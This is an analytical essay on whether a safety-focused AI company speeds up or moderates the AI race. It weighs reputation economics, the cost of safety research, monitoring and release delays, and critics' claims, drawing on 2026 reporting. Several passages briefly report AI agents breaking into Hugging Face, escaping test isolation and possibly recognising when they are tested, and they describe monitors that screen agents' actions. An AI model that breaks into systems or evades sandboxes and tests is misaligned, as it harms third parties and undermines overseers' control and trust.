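Amodei wrote to Calvin that these forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Constantin reports a slightly stronger claim, that the strategy works only at the frontier. Anthropic went further after the White House accord on AI in September, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin objected to the remark, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

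The clearest argument for a safety-focused company to be at the frontier is that if the safest model is mediocre, rivals will conclude that safety reduces quality. In the co-founders' conversation, Amodei said a company has to be competitive, and in some cases lead the industry, while operating safely. If it can, he thinks, the "gravitational pull" on everyone else is very strong.

Karnofsky said that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, its rivals would be delighted, partly because they could recruit more of the people who want to work at the frontier. A company with the most capable models can also give lawmakers early evidence of new dangers, while a company a year behind would have to rely on others for that evidence.

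In 2023, Anthropic explained why its safety research needed large models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from them. Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model was not enough, because interpretability and some training research require a model of one's own.

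These are good reasons to stay close to the frontier, but they don't all require a company to lead. In 2023 Anthropic worried that careful researchers would be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". A lab three months behind could still do most of this research, though it might lose customers and staff.

Templates may spread more easily without a leading company's name on them. The co-founders recall that Amodei and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began discussing what became the Responsible Scaling Policy in late 2022. They first considered stopping at a certain model size until researchers had solved particular safety problems, but replaced this with a series of thresholds, each requiring tests and stronger protections. They wanted a third party to introduce the idea because other companies were less likely to adopt something from a competitor. Christiano designed it, and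 Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

Anthropic's early experience may help explain why Amodei now insists on being at the frontier. In 2022 the company had about 50 staff and a chatbot, Claude, that was more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. It held Claude back, partly to avoid setting off a race. Perrigo writes that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Anthropic was small and few people had heard of it, and its decision to wait evidently did not lead other companies to hold back.

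If a company must be at the frontier to make others safer, then chips, computing deals and faster research are all part of its safety strategy. This is essentially how Amodei answered the first half of Calvin's list. But almost anything that helps Anthropic compete can then count as helping safety. That makes the strategy hard to judge by looking at Anthropic alone, so the better test is whether its rivals change.

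### What a safety reputation is worth

Buyers often learn a product's quality only after paying for it, so a seller could promise high quality and deliver something worse. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why many sellers don't. If buyers pay more than the good product costs to make, an honest seller earns a premium on every future sale, which a seller caught cheating would lose.

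Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on safety work. Customers trust it and pay higher prices, so even after the cost of that work it earns $200 million a year more than it would as an ordinary company. It could secretly stop the work and keep charging the higher prices until customers noticed a year later. That would gain it $1 billion once and lose it $200 million in every later year. At an interest rate of 10%, those losses are equivalent to losing $2 billion today, so the company does better by continuing the work. The same is true whenever the extra profit is above $100 million a year.

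Cheating narrowly pays if customers take two years to notice, because the company saves about $1.91 billion in today's money and loses about $1.82 billion. It also pays if the company doesn't expect its reputation to matter for long. If the company thinks much more powerful AI will transform the market after another five years of premiums, those premiums are worth only about $760 million, and cheating pays even if customers notice within a year. This second case is a particular worry in AI because many people in the industry do expect such a transformation, and a company that believes it is close to winning the race has less reason to protect its reputation for later.

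Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) adds the cost of earning trust. A newcomer has to supply high quality at an ordinary price until buyers trust that quality. In the example, a rival would have to spend $1 billion on a year of safety work before anyone paid extra. It would then earn $200 million a year, an income stream worth $2 billion, so the investment is a good one. The race to the top depends commercially on this incentive. One company shows that the premium exists, and others invest to earn it too.

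But the premium falls as more companies become trustworthy. Once it has dropped to $100 million a year, another rival would have to spend $1 billion to earn a reputation worth $1 billion, so it would have no reason to try. Even on fairly favourable assumptions, then, the reputational race stops at some point. The remaining premium is enough to keep careful companies honest, but may not be enough to make every company careful.

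### Safety that the buyer never notices

In the reputation example, suppose that $400 million of the $1 billion a year pays for work that protects only outsiders, such as filters against biological weapons. Customers probably wouldn't notice if this work stopped, so the company could drop it and keep its whole premium. A larger premium wouldn't help, because the company could still collect all of it without doing the work.

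Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic mostly runs its business as usual, but that its structure as a public benefit corporation lets it do the right thing when its actions affect people who never agreed to the transaction. That may be a reason to expect Anthropic to protect those people, but it gives an ordinary rival no reason to do the same.

More generally, some safety measures protect both customers and outsiders. The co-founders point out that customers don't want models that are easy to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. A bank wants a customer-service assistant that is hard to trick into embarrassing it, and that resistance also makes the model harder to misuse for serious crimes. AI companies competing for the bank's business may therefore protect outsiders as a side effect. But this competition gives them no commercial reason to add safeguards that customers dislike,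 such as Anthropic's strict biological filters.

The best reply comes from campaigns against keeping hens in cages. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded them. The campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains, one at a time, to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Sometimes, he told Wiblin, about ten protesters were enough, because the company disliked the bad publicity and the change was cheap. Once a few companies had agreed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky put compliance with the promises at about 50%, "maybe more", and called the work probably the foundation's most successful programme.

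Karnofsky compares public pressure for AI safeguards to campaigns for better treatment of hens. Hens are not party to the sale of eggs, and customers gain little from their comfort. Yet companies changed their practices because other people cared and could embarrass them. The same could happen with AI safeguards, especially if a well-known developer already uses them and campaigners can ask why its rivals don't. Karnofsky offers this as an analogy rather than a prediction, and says it works only for measures that are cheap for the companies. A cage is also easier to explain than a filter's error rate. Public pressure might therefore get rivals to adopt an inexpensive classifier, but is much less likely to make them delay a model for several months.

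### Rivals that would rather stay different

In *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982), Avner Shaked and John Sutton found another problem. If two companies sell products of the same quality, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and prices fall until neither makes a profit. If one product is better, both companies can charge more than cost. In their model the companies therefore choose different qualities, even when high quality costs nothing extra to produce.

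A small version of the model shows how this could apply to safety. In it, each AI model has a safety score, and the amount buyers will pay for one more point is spread evenly between $1 and $5. Every buyer buys one of two AI models, which are otherwise identical and cost the same to supply. If the safer one is 4 points ahead, its maker will charge $12 above cost and its rival $4 above cost. Three-quarters of buyers choose the safer one, so for every 100 buyers, the safer company makes $900 and its rival $100.

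Suppose the rival closes half of the safety gap. The products are now more alike, so the companies compete harder on price, and their margins fall to $6 and $2. The market still splits three to one, but profits are now $450 and $50. If the rival closes the whole gap, neither company makes a profit. The rival is therefore better off staying less safe, even though safety is free in this example and every buyer wants more of it.

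A safety-focused company's entry can also change who buys from its rival. In the example, the buyers who stay with the less safe model value a safety point at between $1 and $2, compared with a market average of $3. The customers most likely to complain have moved to the safer company, so its rival has less reason to listen to them.

This result is in tension with the hope of Anthropic's co-founders that they can "export" their safety practices, as if these were seat belts that any car maker could copy. In this model, the safer company loses $450 for every 100 buyers when its rival copies only half of its lead, so although it may sincerely want its rivals to become safer, it makes more profit if they don't.

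Two AI companies with the same safeguards could still avoid a price war because their products differ in other ways. One model may be better at coding, another cheaper, and a third already part of the office software that a customer uses. Some customers also treat safety as a condition of buying. If a hospital won't consider a model without certain protections, a rival that offers less can't sell to it. If enough customers do the same, rivals have to match at least those protections.

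This reply is persuasive for protections that buyers can specify in a contract. But once every serious supplier meets the hospital's conditions, the hospital will choose between them on price and performance, and the company that first offered those protections can no longer charge extra for them. It would have to find another safety improvement that customers would pay for, or use its other advantages to fund its safety work.

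## The case that a safety-focused entrant speeds up the race

A safety-focused company has to become a serious rival before it can influence its competitors in the ways Amodei describes. Perrigo reported in 2024 that some critics valued Anthropic's safety research but thought its frontier models made the competition more dangerous.

Critics argue that a safety-focused company speeds up the race by adding a competitor. To have influence, it must stay near the frontier, which takes a lot of money. Investors and customers supply that money because they want better models, so the company has to keep releasing them. In the critics' view, it ends up moving about as fast as the rivals its founders had hoped to moderate.

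### How a careful company gets drawn in

A company can add to the danger just by being close to the leader. In the earlier example from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a newcomer 0.1 behind the leader lowers the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2. The published model gives every company the same enmity, 0.5 in that example, but its reasoning also works if the newcomer's enmity is different. A newcomer with an enmity of only 0.1, which hardly minds who wins as long as they win safely, would leave the leader's safety at 0.8. One with an enmity of 1 would lower it to 0.1. Founders who start a company because they think nobody else can be trusted with powerful AI have high enmity, however much they care about safety, and in this model that makes their company a more dangerous competitor.

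The need for money then makes it hard to slow down. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. But he also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel.

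Spread evenly, those payments come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Its reserves would cover two or three years of the payments, so it could survive a bad year, but its computing commitments are so large that it needs to keep selling a lot of AI. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The claim about slowing down is slightly too strong, because Anthropic announced a six-week training delay in November.

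### Companies founded to be safer than the last one

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit with no need to make money for investors. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

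Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic. One person who spoke with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the group felt it had to leave soon or not at all, because the cost of training a frontier model kept rising. If her account is right, at least some of them expected from the start to compete at the frontier. By March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public.

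Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, so that they would not be rushed by commercial pressure. Within a year investors valued the company at $32 billion. In November 2025, when the company had still not released a product, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might change the plan, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI in the world.

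OpenAI and Anthropic fit the critics' pattern well. Safe Superintelligence had so far kept its promise, though it had needed billions of dollars to do so, and a company that releases nothing gives its rivals little to copy. There is also a selection problem, because a safety-focused company that stayed small and slow would probably not appear in a history like this. Still, founders have repeatedly used the same argument. Altman thought someone had to build AI more responsibly than Google, Amodei later thought the same about OpenAI, and each attempt added another company at the frontier.

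### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was holding back the first version of Claude. It trained the model in spring 2022 and, according to its 2023 statement on safety, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time it thought the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Perrigo writes that the wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei thought waiting had been right but "not totally clear-cut".

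Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Their sources were people who had worked at OpenAI. If they were right, Anthropic helped start the race without releasing anything, because OpenAI couldn't count on it to keep waiting. Anthropic's defenders can still fairly say that the company held back and the race began regardless.

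This is probably the most direct evidence for the critics' case. But the rumour probably brought the public race forward by months at most, since OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT and was preparing to release GPT-4.

### What the critics can document

Some critics in the AI safety community call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and point first to their work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several future Anthropic founders also wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. She reports that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

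The authorship of these papers is documented, but the critics' guess that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without this group and OpenAI is much less certain. Google announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and PaLM, a model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in 2022. Both came after GPT-3, so they can't show what Google would have done without it, but they make a delay of several years harder to believe. The argument also concerns what the founders did at OpenAI, so it doesn't show that leaving to start Anthropic made things worse.

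Another complaint is that Anthropic's leaders privately assured people that they would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only its second-best models. Claude 3 did not fit that policy. Some employees later said that the policy had never been an explicit commitment, only roughly what the company was trying to do at the time.

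The only promise in the 2023 statement was to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. There is good evidence that two well-informed people understood Amodei to be describing a policy, and that Anthropic later acted differently. We can only infer whether he made a promise, explained himself badly or changed his mind. Critics who accuse him of deliberate deception claim more than this evidence supports.

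In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. It made this argument for funding a race within a few weeks of releasing Claude, though start-ups exaggerate when they raise money.

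Some critics go further and claim that Anthropic is now as focused on commerce as OpenAI. To establish that, they would need to know how each company divides its staff, computing capacity and executives' time between products and safety, not just that Anthropic has popular products.

#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his claim that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. He thought their reasons differed. He said people at OpenAI may not have fully taken in the danger. In Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

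Coxon spent three years in total at both companies, although Fortune's headline attributes all three to Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before his shares vested. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that pressure to race would later force people to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

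Coxon is a useful witness to how people at Anthropic justify racing, and he gave up money to speak. His claim that the pressure will erode safety is a prediction. Fortune reports that two current employees publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply makes Coxon's alarm harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether the field would be safer without Anthropic.

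#### Nathan Calvin's list

Most of the facts in Calvin's list of October 2026 are not in dispute. Besides the chip team and the computing deals, he cited Anthropic's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. He also objected to changes in its safety policy, and to a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back. Anthropic has confirmed that it circulated the draft bill he criticised, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

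According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the work on speeding up AI research were ordinary business that predated his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He did not deny that Anthropic was trying to move fast. He and Calvin disagree mainly about whether the influence Anthropic gains is worth the extra speed, which can't be determined from a list of Anthropic's own actions.

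### Safety from second place

Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" is not good advice for a whole industry. Only one company can be first, so if several believe it, they all have to race. According to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026), Amodei repeated President Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" on the day of the White House accord, but added that companies needed to work together to "win safe".

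Anthropic's history suggests that a company needs to be visible and reasonably close to the front to set an example, but does not need to be first. In 2022, Anthropic was too obscure for its restraint to influence others. By September 2023, when it published its safety framework, it was better known but still behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, before Claude 3 gave Anthropic a claim to the best model, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

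The delayed release of Mythos is the best example of something only a leader can do. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems while Anthropic was limiting access, before models with such strong hacking skills became widely available. The delay would have protected very few people if a rival had already released an equally capable model, but he says Anthropic was several months ahead at the time. So Anthropic gave defenders a warning, but it also created the dangerous capability several months before anyone else would have.

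In November, Amodei gave another reason to reject a pause, which is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wrote that stopping development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes the passage. This argument supports keeping American developers ahead of China, but it gives Anthropic no particular reason to be ahead of OpenAI.

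### Would the field be slower without Anthropic?

Whether Anthropic sped up the race depends partly on what its founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company faster, since Amodei had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling there. If they had started a nonprofit for safety research, OpenAI would have lost the same people without gaining a competitor. Critics usually compare Anthropic to something like the nonprofit, while its defenders tend to assume that the talent would have gone to another AI company.

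Anthropic's absence would have slowed the field only if some of its chips and money had not gone to Google, OpenAI or another developer instead. Chips are scarce, so rivals would probably have taken many of them. But Anthropic's demand encouraged suppliers to build more, and some investors who wanted a safety-focused company might not have funded one without that focus.

Other developers are now close enough that removing one company's latest model makes little difference. Zvi's *AI #194* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the week before 12 November 2026. A week later, his *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on Epoch AI's index of overall capability but trailed it by three points on another index. Without Fable, the November frontier would have arrived about a week later.

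That comparison leaves out how much harder OpenAI was working because of Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic has made its rivals 5% faster since the launch of ChatGPT, they would have needed about ten more weeks to get this far without it. Nobody has measured this effect, but the rush to launch ChatGPT suggests that it is real. The several-month lead that Amodei claims for Mythos suggests that Anthropic has also sometimes moved the frontier directly. Together, these make it likely that Anthropic sped up the field, probably by months. It could have done so by years only if Google and the others had been much less willing to build large models than their record suggests.

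Even if critics are right that a safety-focused entrant sped up the race, this made the world less safe only if people would have used the extra time well. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that slower progress can leave a stock of unused computing power, which later lets AI advance more suddenly and disruptively. He thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and guesses that it mattered more than the extra safety research that a slowdown five years earlier would have allowed. His critics reply that racing also leads chipmakers to produce more chips, so using the hardware early does not use up the stock.

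## How much a developer saves by skipping safety work

In the earlier pricing example, safety work cost the leader a hypothetical 10 per unit, and competition from a careless entrant left it able to afford only 8. If the real cost is closer to 1 or 2, an entrant gains little by skipping the work, and a leader with a slightly better product can keep doing all of it.

The draft of Anthropic's share prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed for Reuters in September gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had given a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it filed the public version on 26 October. That version has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's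 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic warns investors that its safety work may make its models improve more slowly "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", according to Yeni Safak, but the warning does not include an estimate of the slowdown. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public. Any estimate of the cost has to come from figures developers have given elsewhere.

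### Computing power

The best figure for computing comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic found that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety work, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The figure presumably also excludes the filters that check customers' requests, because serving customers isn't research.

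If an entrant had the same computers as Anthropic and used all of them to make its models more capable, it would match a year of Anthropic's progress in about 343 days, roughly three weeks sooner. The real gain is probably smaller, because 6% more computing power rarely produces 6% more progress.

The financial saving also looks small. Anthropic's cloud contracts average between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. If it spent $50 billion a year and half went to research, which is a guess, 6% of the research spending would be $1.5 billion, or about 2% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Saving that much wouldn't bring Anthropic close to matching the price of Moonshot's half-price Kimi model.

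A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence, and competition may already be holding the 6% safety share down. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI, but it didn't say which way the safety share would move. If the share would rise, it is low now partly because of competitive pressure, which a careless entrant increases.

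After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that it says adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Inexpensive detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful AI agents for investigation. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, the 20% applies only to the work being monitored and varies a lot between tasks. If half of a company's computing needed monitoring at that rate, its total computing bill would rise by 10%.

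In August OpenAI required this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests with tools. It also monitored every use of its Astra model. By November it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An entrant that skipped all this monitoring could save more than it would by dropping safety research, but it would know less about what its agents were doing on its own systems.

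Monitoring doesn't seem to interrupt much work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. Mint reports that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 cases a week to people. Most of the cost is extra computing rather than staff.

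### Staff

When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, he also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most of them came from the teams that train the models and run them efficiently. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that the company was now moving more than 100 other employees, including some senior team leaders.

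Pay for the reassigned staff is a minor cost for a company of Anthropic's size. Even at $5 million each a year, a high estimate, 150 people would cost $750 million, or about 1% of revenue. The larger loss is that experienced people stop working on the next model. Anthropic didn't say how many people remained on the training teams, so it could have moved a twentieth of the teams' staff or a third. The lost work also overlaps with the delay, since staff who would have spent December training the new model presumably had less to do.

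Much of the work described in the announcement is ordinary computer security on a large scale. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly written by Claude, and building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks, even after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining ahead of its share sale. We don't know how much of the work continued elsewhere, so we can't tell whether this saved much or mainly changed who reported to whom.

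### Lost sales

Anthropic's biological safeguards show how safety work can drive away customers. In the reply to Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei explained that the filters have to miss very few dangerous requests and therefore block many harmless ones. Months of work had not solved this. He said Anthropic had seen worrying results when it tested whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and had blocked what looked like real attempts.

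A filter that catches more dangerous questions can also refuse many more harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten out of a million biology questions are dangerous. A loose filter stops nine of them and refuses 0.1% of the harmless questions, about 1,000. A stricter filter stops all ten but refuses 1%, about 10,000. Stopping the last dangerous question therefore means refusing 9,000 more harmless ones. Nearly everyone the stricter filter refuses is a legitimate user, who then has a reason to try a competitor.

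An entrant without such a filter saves the cost of running it and can also sell to the people it annoys, as Amodei says rivals already do. He did not estimate the lost revenue, and he had a reason to stress it because he was defending Anthropic's record. The lost sales are probably mainly to biologists and drug companies, rather than to programmers and office workers who never ask questions that trigger the filter.

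Amodei also says Anthropic gave up significant short-term business by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries. He believes no other frontier developer has done this. This cost doesn't come from safety work in the usual sense, because a rival could test its models just as carefully and still sell to those customers. But the refusal leaves revenue for less restrictive competitors.

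### Time

The cost of delay is harder to estimate, and Anthropic's business depends on avoiding delay. In the draft prospectus, the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. The table compares three delays from 2026 with the gaps between developers. It uses three months for the "few months" that Amodei says separate American companies, Epoch AI's average of four months for open models, and Amodei's range of six to twelve months for Chinese ones.

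| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in some training | 15% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run | 46% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Anthropic's four-month wait to release Mythos widely | 133% | 100% | 67% | 33% |

These delays are much longer than the time saved on computing. An entrant that did none of the safety research Anthropic does would gain at most three weeks a year, but skipping one wait like the one for Mythos would gain it four months. That only helps an entrant whose model is dangerous enough for a careful company to hold back, so an entrant that is a year behind has no such wait to skip.

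#### The wait for Mythos

It is uncertain how long Anthropic's lead with Mythos will last. According to eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies might have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without similar safeguards. Anthropic first had such models in February, so this implies a lead of ten to sixteen months, and a four-month wait would use up 25% to 40% of it. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits by October, two months before the earliest date Anthropic predicted, though it may have been further behind at other things.

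Selected partners also had access to Mythos during those months. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to this group, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, most of which fell within the wait. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but the wait clearly didn't stop customers from buying Anthropic's other models.

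Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In his review of the essay, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but thinks that at other times circumstances forced its decision in ways outsiders couldn't easily see. If so, Anthropic gave up less in some of these cases than it appears. For example, a company without enough computers to serve a new model widely would lose little by delaying its release.

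#### The six-week training delay

The training delay announced in November leaves today's products on sale but makes the next ones late. Holding back a finished model instead loses sales of that model, though the company can still use it in its own research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Most of the cost of the training delay will therefore come in 2027, if it comes at all.

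Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, although Anthropic's shares rose on the day he announced the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is continuing its smaller research projects and can use what it learns from them in the January training run, so it could lose less than six weeks of progress. It could also lose more, because Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security were still not good enough by then.

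Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. This probably delays progress by much less than two weeks, because the researchers still have the previous model. They lose a little over two days if the new model would make their work 20% faster, and one week if it would double their speed. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

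#### When rivals wait too

A delay hurts a company less if its competitors are also waiting. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Ruwitch (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* that the company was strengthening the isolation of its test systems so that agents couldn't escape again. Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, so only OpenAI was delayed.

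By November both companies were accepting delays. OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If one company waits six weeks and its rival waits two, the first loses only four weeks to that rival, or 31% of a three-month lead. But an entrant that doesn't wait gains six weeks on the first company and two on its rival.

Safety work may delay releases for longer in future. CBS News reports that Anthropic has warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested. Good results are less reassuring if so, and developers would need more testing to reach the same confidence. An entrant that skipped the tests would then save more time than it would now.

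### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety work makes a model easier to sell, so an entrant loses money by skipping it. The best example is training models to follow instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and often did that instead of what the user wanted. The researchers paid people to write good answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its scores to train the first model further.

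People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training, though this doesn't include the pay of the people who wrote and ranked answers. A competitor would therefore have little reason to skip the extra training to save computing power.

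But the trained model also followed bad instructions. When the researchers asked it for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Customers benefit from a model that follows their instructions, whether or not those instructions are good for anyone else. An entrant can therefore keep this part of alignment and leave out the filters and refusals that protect other people.

Security can also pay for itself, since it protects the developer's property. A company that publishes its weights has much less to protect, although it still wouldn't want an intruder in its systems. Such a company does save money by skipping some security work.

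### What DeepSeek and xAI left out

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it claimed was only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the system card didn't mention any pre-release safety testing, though DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. The article says V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be truly dangerous, but objects that a developer needs to test for danger before publishing weights, because it can't take them back.

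xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Both worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, as Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, reports. An anonymous researcher who tried the model found no meaningful safeguards, which is evidence about the product but not about what xAI had tested.

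A company that runs safety tests but doesn't publish the results saves very little, because it avoids only the work of writing a report and perhaps some embarrassment. One that skips the tests can also release its model earlier. But DeepSeek probably saves more by publishing its weights than by skipping tests. Other people can run the model on their own computers, where DeepSeek doesn't have to pay for filters or monitoring and couldn't enforce them anyway. A biologist who finds Claude too restrictive can download a model like V3.2 and remove whatever refusals it has.

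xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after launching the model. Waiting for the card would have delayed the launch by about six weeks at most, and probably less, since xAI had little reason to finish the card quickly once the model was on sale.

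## Whether customers and investors pay for safety

Anthropic's safety research uses about $1.5 billion of computing power a year, by the rough estimate above. A premium of about 2% on Claude would cover that. Nobody could find a premium that small in public data, because AI prices change too fast. Morningstar figures in Yeni Safak show that the price of processing text fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026.

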